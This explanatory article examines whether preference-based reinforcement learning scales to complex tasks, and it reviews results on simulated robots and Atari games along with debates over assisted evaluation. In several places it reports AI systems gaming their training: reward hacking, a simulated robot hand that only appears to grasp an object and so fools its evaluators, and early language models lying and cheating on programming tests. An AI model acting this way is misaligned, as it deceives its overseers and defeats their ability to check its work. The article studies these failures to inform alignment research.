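# Whether training on human preferences scales from small control tasks to complex environments

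## How an agent is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a robot's joint angles or the screen of a video game, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. Someone has to supply the reward, and for much of what people want done, nobody knows how to write it down. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but cleaning a table has no score, and a rough formula for it may well produce an agent that earns the reward and leaves the table dirty.

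Training on human preferences replaces the reward formula with human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network learns to predict such choices, and the agent trains on the network's output as its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled this idea up to agents built from large neural networks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the older term for the method is preference-based reinforcement learning. The newer term, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increasingly covers other signals too, such as numerical ratings and corrections. The method is best known for its use in training language models. Researchers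 disagree about whether it stays reliable as tasks grow more complex, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure.

### The training loop

One of the 2017 tasks was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to define in terms of joint angles and velocities.

The agent starts with a random policy, so the first clips show a leg flailing about. The software cuts the record of the agent's observations and actions into segments of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs, as video clips. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and this judgement is called a preference label. The software stores a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards a "can't tell". For the standard benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues mostly used contractors. They gave them a description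 of one or two sentences and told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by what the clip showed. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

A second network, the reward model, then learns from the stored labels to predict how good a behaviour is. It assigns a number to each pair of observation and action, and the policy trains to maximise the sum of those numbers. This saves human effort because the reward model scores every step the agent takes, most of which nobody has watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time, while the agent had about 70 hours of simulated experience.

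These steps run at the same time. As the policy improves, its new behaviour yields new clips, people label them, the labels change the reward model, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Because the reward keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. They also collected more of the labels early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on, to half its initial level after two million time steps.

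The 2017 system trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels and averaged their outputs to get the reward. It asked a person to compare the pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. A direct sequel, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), selected clips at random instead.

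### From choices to a reward

A label has no number in it, only a choice, and the agent needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is

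$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second. The formula then gives a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 0.73, that the human prefers the first clip. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

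People also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes the probability in the example only slightly, to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 0.71. The correction matters more when one clip is much better than the other. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a one in 22,000 chance of winning, so a single mistaken click would badly distort the model. The correction keeps that chance from falling below 5%.

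Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its predictions match the labels, which comes down to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} \big( m \log p + (1-m) \log (1-p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $m$ is the label, which is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ for a tie. With the uncorrected prediction of 0.73, the pair adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss if the person chose the first clip, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two clips' totals towards each other and eventually past each other.

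Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them, which is why they asked for comparisons. However, a comparison carries little information. The label applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which of its steps (25 in the Atari games) led to the preference, so the network has to infer this from what preferred clips have in common.

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out a mismatch built into the procedure. Fitting makes the reward model good at predicting comparisons, but the agent tries to maximise the model's output. A model can correctly rank nearly every clip that people have seen and still give a high reward to some behaviour that nobody has seen.

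### Hidden rewards and synthetic labels

Training on preferences is meant to work without a written reward, but most experiments use environments that have one so that experimenters can measure the results. When a person's wishes are the only standard, experimenters can show videos and ask whether the robot looks right, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip, but they cannot measure the result numerically. In a game, they can hide the score from the agent, train it on preferences alone, and then check what it scored. The score serves as the true reward, the measure of what is really wanted. A common measure of success is the agent's average true reward divided by that of an ordinary agent trained directly on the true reward, so 1 means a match.

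To hide the reward from the agent, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also kept episodes going after a robot fell over, because ending an episode at each failure would reveal part of the task.

When the true reward is known, a program can also use it to produce the labels, by picking whichever segment earned more. These synthetic labels are free and immediate, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. In the 2017 robot tasks, each curve for synthetic labels averages five runs, while each curve for human labels shows one. Ibarz and colleagues also used synthetic labels in most of their experiments.

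A program that never errs is a more reliable teacher than a person, though. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-trained agents, includes simulated teachers with human failings. One chooses between clips by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their true total rewards, each multiplied by a constant $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, at $\beta = 1$ it prefers a clip worth 3 to one worth 2 with probability 0.73, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect consistency. Another gives the wrong answer one time in ten, which is twice the error rate that the 2017 correction allows for on a clear-cut pair. Others give extra weight to the end of the clip, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare a tie when the clips are nearly equal. On two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, the algorithms tested performed fairly well with ties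 and skipped questions but often did badly with wrong answers.

A simulated teacher compares clips using the true reward, even when noise makes some of its answers wrong. Unlike a person, it can't misjudge a clip because of the camera angle. Experiments with synthetic labels can therefore show whether a reward model recovers a goal from comparisons, but not whether people could have supplied those comparisons.

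### Online feedback and frozen reward models

The loop described above uses online feedback, in which people keep labelling the agent's current behaviour throughout training. The alternative is a frozen reward model, which gets no further labels while an agent trains on it.

The timing of the labels matters because training changes what the agent does. A reward model fitted only to clips of a beginner has to extrapolate when it scores more skilled behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the agent in Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys. With online feedback, people label new clips during training, so they can mark such a habit down, and refitting the reward model on the new labels corrects the reward. This works only if the habit appears in the clips and people recognise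 it as bad.

Experimenters can end up with a frozen reward model in two ways. They can stop labelling early, as in the Pong test, or they can finish a run with online feedback, keep its reward model, and train a new agent on it from scratch. The second is the harder test if the new agent trains to convergence (until the score it is optimising stops improving), because it then has time to search for the model's errors.

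A proxy reward is anything the agent trains on in place of the true reward, such as a learned reward or a handwritten formula. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy without achieving what was wanted. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. A relearning failure occurs when a new agent trains badly on a learned reward that worked for the original agent, which was trained alongside the reward.

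### Before 2017

The idea is older than the large networks. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented TAMER, in which a person watched the agent and rated its recent actions by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent took whichever action had the highest predicted approval. Using a linear model over features of the board, it learned to clear about 66 lines of Tetris a game by its third game. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, used rankings instead of ratings, with one robot in a maze and two robots interacting. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a simulated expert compared each whole run with the best one so far. About 15 rankings were enough to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill or dose a simulated cancer patient, tasks whose states were two numbers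 each. The reward was also linear, but its features came from automatic clustering of the sensor readings rather than hand-coding. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, introduced comparisons of short clips, the format that the 2017 work adopted, but they used an automated expert, hand-made features and at most four state variables. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of the user's mistakes and tried the method on a small humanoid robot, whose task they reduced to 13 or 20 states.

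### What "complex" can mean

The step from such tasks to Atari games changed several different things at once. Calling a task "complex" doesn't distinguish between them, even though a task can be hard in one respect and easy in the others.

In the plainest sense, a more complex control task has more degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which a body can move. Christiano and colleagues wrote that earlier continuous tasks had four and their own simulated robots had dozens. Pixel input adds a different kind of complexity. In the robot tasks, the networks received positions and velocities directly. An Atari agent received four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, about 28,000 numbers, and the reward model had to locate the ball or the submarine in them before it could estimate rewards. Lee and colleagues left images out of their benchmark because learning to interpret them brings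 separate problems.

An action is hard to judge from a short clip when its benefit comes long after the clip ends. In Seaquest, a submarine game, going up for air may look like a waste of two seconds but prevent a loss a minute later. The method partly addresses this because the learning algorithm adds up predicted rewards over time, so people need only recognise the good or bad outcome when a clip shows it. TAMER, which maximised immediate approval, had no such mechanism, and Knox and Stone named delayed results as a problem for future work.

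If every clip shows the same aimless wandering, a person has no basis for preferring one over another. This is a problem in hard-exploration tasks, where the agent must perform a long and specific sequence of actions before anything worth preferring happens. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs and jumps through rooms looking for keys. Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress in this game from preferences alone.

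Rare events cause a similar problem late in training, when the agent is already competent. In 2017, people made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, covering 11,000 clips. If a dangerous mistake occurred in one clip out of 10,000 and clips were selected at random, people would see it about once. One label has little effect on a reward model fitted to thousands.

Finally, some behaviour is hard for people to judge even when they can see it. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth. For work where visual cues like this would not help, such as a long computer program, some researchers propose assisted evaluation, in which a person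 still makes the judgement but an AI helps by critiquing the behaviour, breaking it into smaller parts or arguing about it.

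## Three views on whether the method scales

Researchers agree that preference training worked on simple simulated robots, but disagree about whether it will scale to tasks such as writing software or securing a computer network. Optimists expect the method to keep working as tasks become more complex. Sceptics think its main weakness, reward hacking, is hard to see in small tasks. A third group expects the method to work where people can judge the results and to need assisted evaluation elsewhere.

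### Why it might scale

The optimists start from the fact that people can recognise good behaviour they can't produce or define, such as Hopper's backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a research programme on this idea, aimed at work as broad as software engineering or running a business. It assumes that a network can learn accurately enough what a user wants, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

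In support of the first, Leike and colleagues pointed out that most people learn to understand what others want, and that networks had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. They also gave an existence proof. If the user would find at least one history (a complete record of what the agent saw and did) acceptable, then some reward function leads the agent to produce an acceptable history. One such function rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the acceptable set. The proof doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from a practical number of labels, and Leike and colleagues left that question open.

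Leike and colleagues drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to support the second assumption. With known algorithms, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, but checking a proposed trip takes little time. Most computer scientists believe that such gaps between finding and checking are real. The assumption fails for some tasks because a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to work out. Leike and colleagues argued that the gap returns if the user also asks for an explanation. The analogy is imperfect because a fixed rule decides whether a round trip is valid, while a person judging a business plan may not know which consequences to check.

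If judging behavior is easier than demonstrating it, people can leave the harder task to the agent, which can then become better than its teacher. Someone who teaches Go by demonstration has to know good moves, while someone who judges results only has to know who won, and the learning algorithm works out which moves mattered.

The method also has to work without taking too much human time. Christiano and colleagues reported that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, on much more complex tasks, but used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge. Leike and colleagues hoped that the time needed might even fall in future, because an agent that has learned many real-world tasks may already have concepts such as cooperation and fairness, and the user would then only need to connect the reward to them. They also cautioned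 that networks don't share human assumptions about how to solve a task, so more labels alone may not be enough.

Optimists rely on online feedback to deal with loopholes, so they don't expect a frozen reward model to keep working. Leike and colleagues cited the failures of frozen reward models as a reason to keep labelling. This is hard to reconcile with another advantage they claimed, that developers can plug a more capable agent into an existing reward-modelling setup. If the reward needed constant correction for the old agent, people will have to keep watching the new one too, and spot loopholes as quickly as it finds them.

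Recent work on language models has revived the optimistic case. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, describes preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million examples from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size increased. Accuracy on questions with well-defined answers improved only in the larger models, and accuracy on matters of taste showed no such trend. These results support the assumption that networks can learn what people want, at least where there is a fact to learn. But they measure how well a model judges the texts it is given, not what happens when an agent optimises the model's score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to build a large dataset from limited human labelling. People check the data for quality, a language model uses their preferences as a guide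 to label examples in bulk, and the software looks for more examples of the kinds that the reward model gets wrong. This process produced 26 million preference pairs.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers, was optimistic about current systems in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay about language models at the AI company Anthropic. He had worried that heavy reinforcement learning would make the models deceptive, and some early models did lie and cheat on programming tests. During 2025, simple measures such as adding training data made newer models behave much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result. Because the measures included several kinds of training, the improvement can't be credited to preference labels alone.

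### Why small successes might mislead

Leike and colleagues themselves called reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also described how a richer environment could make it worse. Tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and a reward model is a neural network. An agent has to bring about a situation that produces a misleading observation, because it can't feed the reward model arbitrary images. It has far more ways to do this in a web browser than when balancing a pole on a cart, where there are few. An agent that finds no loophole while balancing the pole may therefore have had none available to it.

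Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) set out the sceptical case at length in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divided the method's problems into tractable ones (such as careless labelling), which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which only a different method could fully solve. In their view, one fundamental problem is that a reward model can generalise wrongly even from correct labels, because many different reward functions fit the same labels, however many there are. Another is that people label what looks good to them, so the agent learns to produce that, which may not be what benefits them.

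Comparisons can also mislead when people overlook something. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a person always rates action A at 1, but rates action B at 10 when they notice its benefit (40% of the time) and at 0 otherwise. The average rating is 4 for B and 1 for A, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. If each clip shows one action, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives A the higher reward, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

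*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument in general terms, as the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, what people want depends on many features $z$ of a behaviour, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, so the true reward is $r^* = f(z)$. The reward model computes a cruder score, $e = C(z)$, which leaves out some of the differences that affect $f$. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then get the same score, and if the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training pushes the agent towards it. This explains how reward hacking can occur with any imperfect reward. How often it occurs depends on whether the agent finds the loophole more easily than the intended behaviour, which only experiments can determine.

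Sceptics expect agents to find loopholes more easily as they improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. Their proxies were handwritten formulas, however, and not learned from preferences. They predicted that reward hacking would get worse as developers put more resources into training, unless someone found countermeasures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) repeats the claim that more capable and general agents are better at finding subtle flaws in a reward. Wang and colleagues warn that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can lead to massive failure in a complex task. Leike and colleagues, however, noted that a more capable agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe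 situations.

Sceptics also doubt that online feedback will catch every error. It is better suited to correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. Behaviour that scores too highly keeps appearing in new clips, where people can correct it. But if the reward model in Seaquest wrongly gives a low score to surfacing for air, the agent stops surfacing, new clips no longer show it, and people cannot correct the score. Casper and colleagues warned that errors could build up in this way once the agent stops trying varied behaviour, though they classed the problem as tractable.

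Few sceptics want to go back to handwritten rewards. Casper and colleagues accept that learning from people can reduce reward hacking compared with handwritten rewards, and they recommend using it alongside other safety measures. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that preference training offers no way to tell real alignment from learned deception, because the agent is gaming the evaluation. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, and say there is no sharp line between tractable and fundamental problems.

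### Why human judgement might set the limit

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as classifying an image. Preference training is useful for harder tasks, like the backflip, that people can judge but not demonstrate. In still harder tasks, people can't tell whether the behaviour is correct even by watching it, because any flaws are too subtle.

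*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. People might be able to judge the results after several years, but an agent can't learn from feedback that slow. Developers would have to use a quicker proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and the agent might learn to keep up false appearances.

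On this view, the size of an environment matters less than whether people can tell what went right or wrong in it. Preference training may work better for a vast game with a clear winner than for a one-page program with a hidden flaw. When people can no longer tell, they still provide labels and the reward may keep rising, so the training figures may not reveal the problem. Supporters of this view have proposed several forms of assisted evaluation as the remedy.

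Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train an agent on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge a harder task, and repeat. For example, people training an agent to write a novel would use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. Each assistant's job has to be simpler than the job it helps to evaluate. If the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may handle that aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues also didn't know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

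In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, a person splits a difficult question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current agent, and combines their answers. The agent then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better assistants in the next round. This works only if people can break the questions that matter into parts that the agent can answer.

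In debate, two agents argue in front of a human judge, and each trains to win. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion). The judge has no time to count them, so Alice must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the other agent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 30 splits, only one number is left in dispute and the judge can test it, so Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

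Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems whose answers are quick to check directly. Debate would still use reward models, trained to predict the judges' verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate.

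The prime-counting example works because the halves combine by addition. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that most evidence doesn't combine so simply. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this worry for research done by AI. If ten safety tests share a mistaken assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one, and a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work for such research, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

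*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises another concern, that human judges may defer too readily to an AI they believe knows more than they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of several oversight methods, every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step rewards for agents in commercial use.

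Researchers at Anthropic have recently restated the basic argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that people could still find and fix problems in the models of the time by reading records of what the models did, but would have no reliable answer to check against if a system's work were too complex to understand. Leike drew the same boundary in a 2026 essay. He described current alignment work as "on easy mode" and reported little progress on difficult tasks without clear criteria, although his team had focused its assisted-evaluation research on such tasks for much of 2025.

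### Where the views part

Many of these researchers hold parts of more than one view. Paul Christiano led the 2017 work on preferences and later co-wrote the proposals for debate and amplification. Dario Amodei co-wrote all three. David Krueger co-wrote the 2018 case for reward modelling and the 2023 account of its fundamental limits. The three views differ on seven questions that experiments can at least partly answer.

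- Does an agent trained on preferences keep up with one trained on the true reward as tasks get harder? Optimists expect more labels and better algorithms to close most gaps. Sceptics expect results from small tasks to overstate how well the method will do.
- How fast does the need for human time grow? The method is practical only if the number of labels rises much more slowly than the agent's experience. Rare events and long tasks could prevent this, even if the reward model generalises well.
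- Does a learned reward survive when a new agent trains on it to convergence? Failure here would support the sceptics' claim that loopholes are common. Optimists could reply that the test removes the online feedback they rely on, so the results with continued labelling matter just as much.
- Do more capable agents exploit an imperfect reward more? If the true reward falls as agents improve, progress in reinforcement learning makes the method less safe. If it usually rises, developers can benefit from better agents without a perfect reward.
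- Can people tell good behaviour from bad in complex environments? Supporters of assisted evaluation expect this to decide where the method stops working. Synthetic labels can't settle this question.
- Does AI assistance make human judgements more accurate, and does it still help when the agent is much more capable than the judge? Assistance that improves people's confidence more than their accuracy would make matters worse.
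- What changes when the agent and the reward model start out as large pretrained models, networks that have already learned from huge amounts of text? They may need fewer labels to understand what people want, and they can act as assistants. They may also be better at working out what an evaluator will approve.

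## Learning performance in small control tasks and in harder games

In 2017, agents trained on preferences nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. On Atari games, the same method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning in some games and much worse in others. Only part of that gap comes from the use of preferences, and the rest comes from the learning algorithms and from games in which an untrained agent finds no behavior worth rewarding.

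### Eight simulated robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues ran the robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of them, the agent moves a cart to balance a single or double pole. In Reacher, it moves a robot arm to bring a green dot on the arm as close as possible to a red one. In the other five, bodies called Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant mostly have to travel to the right. The researchers included the single pole for comparison because earlier work had studied tasks of about that difficulty.

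For each task, one agent learned from 700 human labels, others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and others trained directly on the true reward. With 700 labels, the preference-trained agents nearly matched the average performance of the agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward.

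A reward fitted to comparisons can beat the reward that generated those comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this happens because the reward model learns to give positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. An agent then gets credit for a promising start as well as for the result, which researchers call reward shaping. People can shape rewards too. Labellers for the Ant task were told to care first about whether the robot was standing upright, and the agent trained on their labels clearly outperformed the one trained on synthetic labels.

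The tasks were also easy for a reward model. Every true reward was a second-degree polynomial of numbers the network received directly, and Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler kind of reward model would have been enough. They also removed the penalties for large torques (twisting forces at the joints), because a person watching a clip can't see torque. This made the test fairer to the labellers, but the near-match therefore applies only to goals visible on a screen.

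The method could also teach behaviours that had no written reward function, such as Hopper's backflip. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

### Seven Atari games

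Each game got 5,500 human labels, nearly eight times as many as each robot task, and the agents trained for 50 million steps. As with the robot tasks, the results for human labels come from only one run per game, while those for synthetic labels and for ordinary agents average three runs.

In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the game's score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually performed nearly as well as those trained on the score, but took longer to get there. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up but still improved a lot. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and they reached a score of about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

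Human labels usually did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, human labels produced a better agent than the game's score did. An agent that steers at random rarely overtakes a car, so A3C, the algorithm used for the Atari games, learned little from the score, and synthetic labels based on the score didn't help much either. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. It did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, trained on the score.

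On the robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each clip, even though the totals contain more information. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the robots' rewards vary widely in size, which makes totals hard to predict. This advantage did not carry over to the Atari games, where they effectively reduced each reward to its sign and neither approach was consistently better.

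In the 2017 results, the gap widened from robots to Atari. The input, the learning algorithm and the structure of the true reward all changed at the same time, so the results don't show why the gap widened.

### The effect of the learning algorithm

Ibarz and colleagues kept the design of the Atari reward model mostly the same but replaced A3C with a version of DQN, which estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to and reuses stored experience. They tested six of the seven earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration is difficult in them. The agents trained for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 labels, mostly synthetic.

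The table compares scores in the six shared games for agents that learned from synthetic preference labels alone.

| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels (2017) | DQN, 3,400 labels (2018) | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

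With the new algorithm, the score in Enduro rose from zero to 1,600 and the score in Breakout rose fivefold, but the scores in BeamRider and Qbert fell by more than half. A poor score in one of these games is therefore weak evidence that preferences can't convey the game's goal, because another algorithm may do much better with similar labels.

Extra labels had a less consistent effect. When they were doubled from 3,400 to 6,800, scores rose in Breakout but fell in BeamRider and Qbert. Each figure comes from only a few runs, so some of this may be chance. Optimists hope that better algorithms or more labels will close the gaps, and the comparison still gives more support to the hope for better algorithms.

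### Why exploration limits what people can teach

Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and additional labels didn't help them in Hero.

In such games, an untrained agent rarely does anything worth preferring, so many of the labels are ties. With $m = ½$, the reward model's loss for a pair becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p).$$

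The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at $\log 2$ or about 0.69, when $p = ½$, meaning the reward model gives both clips the same total. A long series of ties therefore trains the model to give similar rewards to everything the agent does. The rewards then don't favor any particular behavior, so the agent's next clips look like the last ones. Ibarz and colleagues found that ties made up a high proportion of the labels in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

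An agent trained on the game's own score has a similar problem, because it earns nothing until it reaches something valuable. All three added games are very hard to play well without demonstrations, even for an agent trained on the score. The failure in Montezuma's Revenge therefore shows that replacing the score with preferences doesn't make exploration easier, but not that a learned reward is worse than the true one in hard games.

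Ibarz and colleagues found that when human labellers favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, this produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In principle, human labels could still make exploration easier, because a person can see that one clip ends nearer to a ladder than the other and reward the difference, much as people did in Enduro.

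### How far demonstrations helped

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate the recordings before anyone compared clips. The first clips therefore came from an agent that had already learned something about the game, which gave people more to compare. The agent then trained on preferences, with the recordings still in its store of experience.

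Some runs also used the recordings to produce labels automatically. The software paired each of the agent's first clips with a random clip of the expert and marked the expert's clip as better, so 500 initial comparisons yielded another 1,000.

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Combining demonstrations with preference labels beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where training on ordinary preference labels made the agent lose much of what it had learned from the expert. Adding the automatic labels reversed much of that loss.

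Ibarz and colleagues tested how close these agents came to ordinary reinforcement learning by comparing them with agents that had the true reward and the same kind of demonstrations. The preference-trained agents in the table had 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic labels.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned ÷ true | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 | 16,204 |
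| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 | 74,374 |

The learned reward did better than the true one in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. In the median game, Qbert, it produced 64% of the score that the true reward produced. (Pong has no such percentage because its scores can be negative.) The gap between the two rewards is much larger here than on the 2017 robots.

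Ibarz and colleagues objected to reading the table as a like-for-like comparison, because the labels covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, while the ordinary agent received a reward at every step. They added that an ordinary agent that saw the reward on only 1% of its steps would do very poorly. The objection is fair if the question is how much an agent can learn from a given amount of feedback. But if the question is whether preferences can replace a true reward in a hard game, the final score is the relevant measure, and the ordinary agent usually scored higher.

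In Montezuma's Revenge, the preference-trained agent scored less than a tenth of what the expert did, but the agent trained on the true reward didn't do much better. Most of the gap in score with the expert therefore has little to do with preferences.

Seaquest is the clearest failure, and the test setup was part of the cause. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent to avoid giving away the goal, and replaced them with a small penalty. The penalty for running out of air was then smaller than the reward the agent could gain by staying down and shooting, so it never learned to surface. Preferences also failed to convey how much more valuable it was to collect all the divers and bring them up than to shoot enemies.

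In any task, a single comparison shows which of two clips is better but not by how much. If one clip is worth 10 points, a perfectly consistent labeller will prefer a clip worth 11 to it, and will also prefer a clip worth 100. To learn that the second difference is much larger, the reward model needs comparisons with clips whose values lie in between, and it may never get them. This hardly matters in a task where every good event is worth about the same, but it matters a lot when the agent has to give up many small rewards for one large one.

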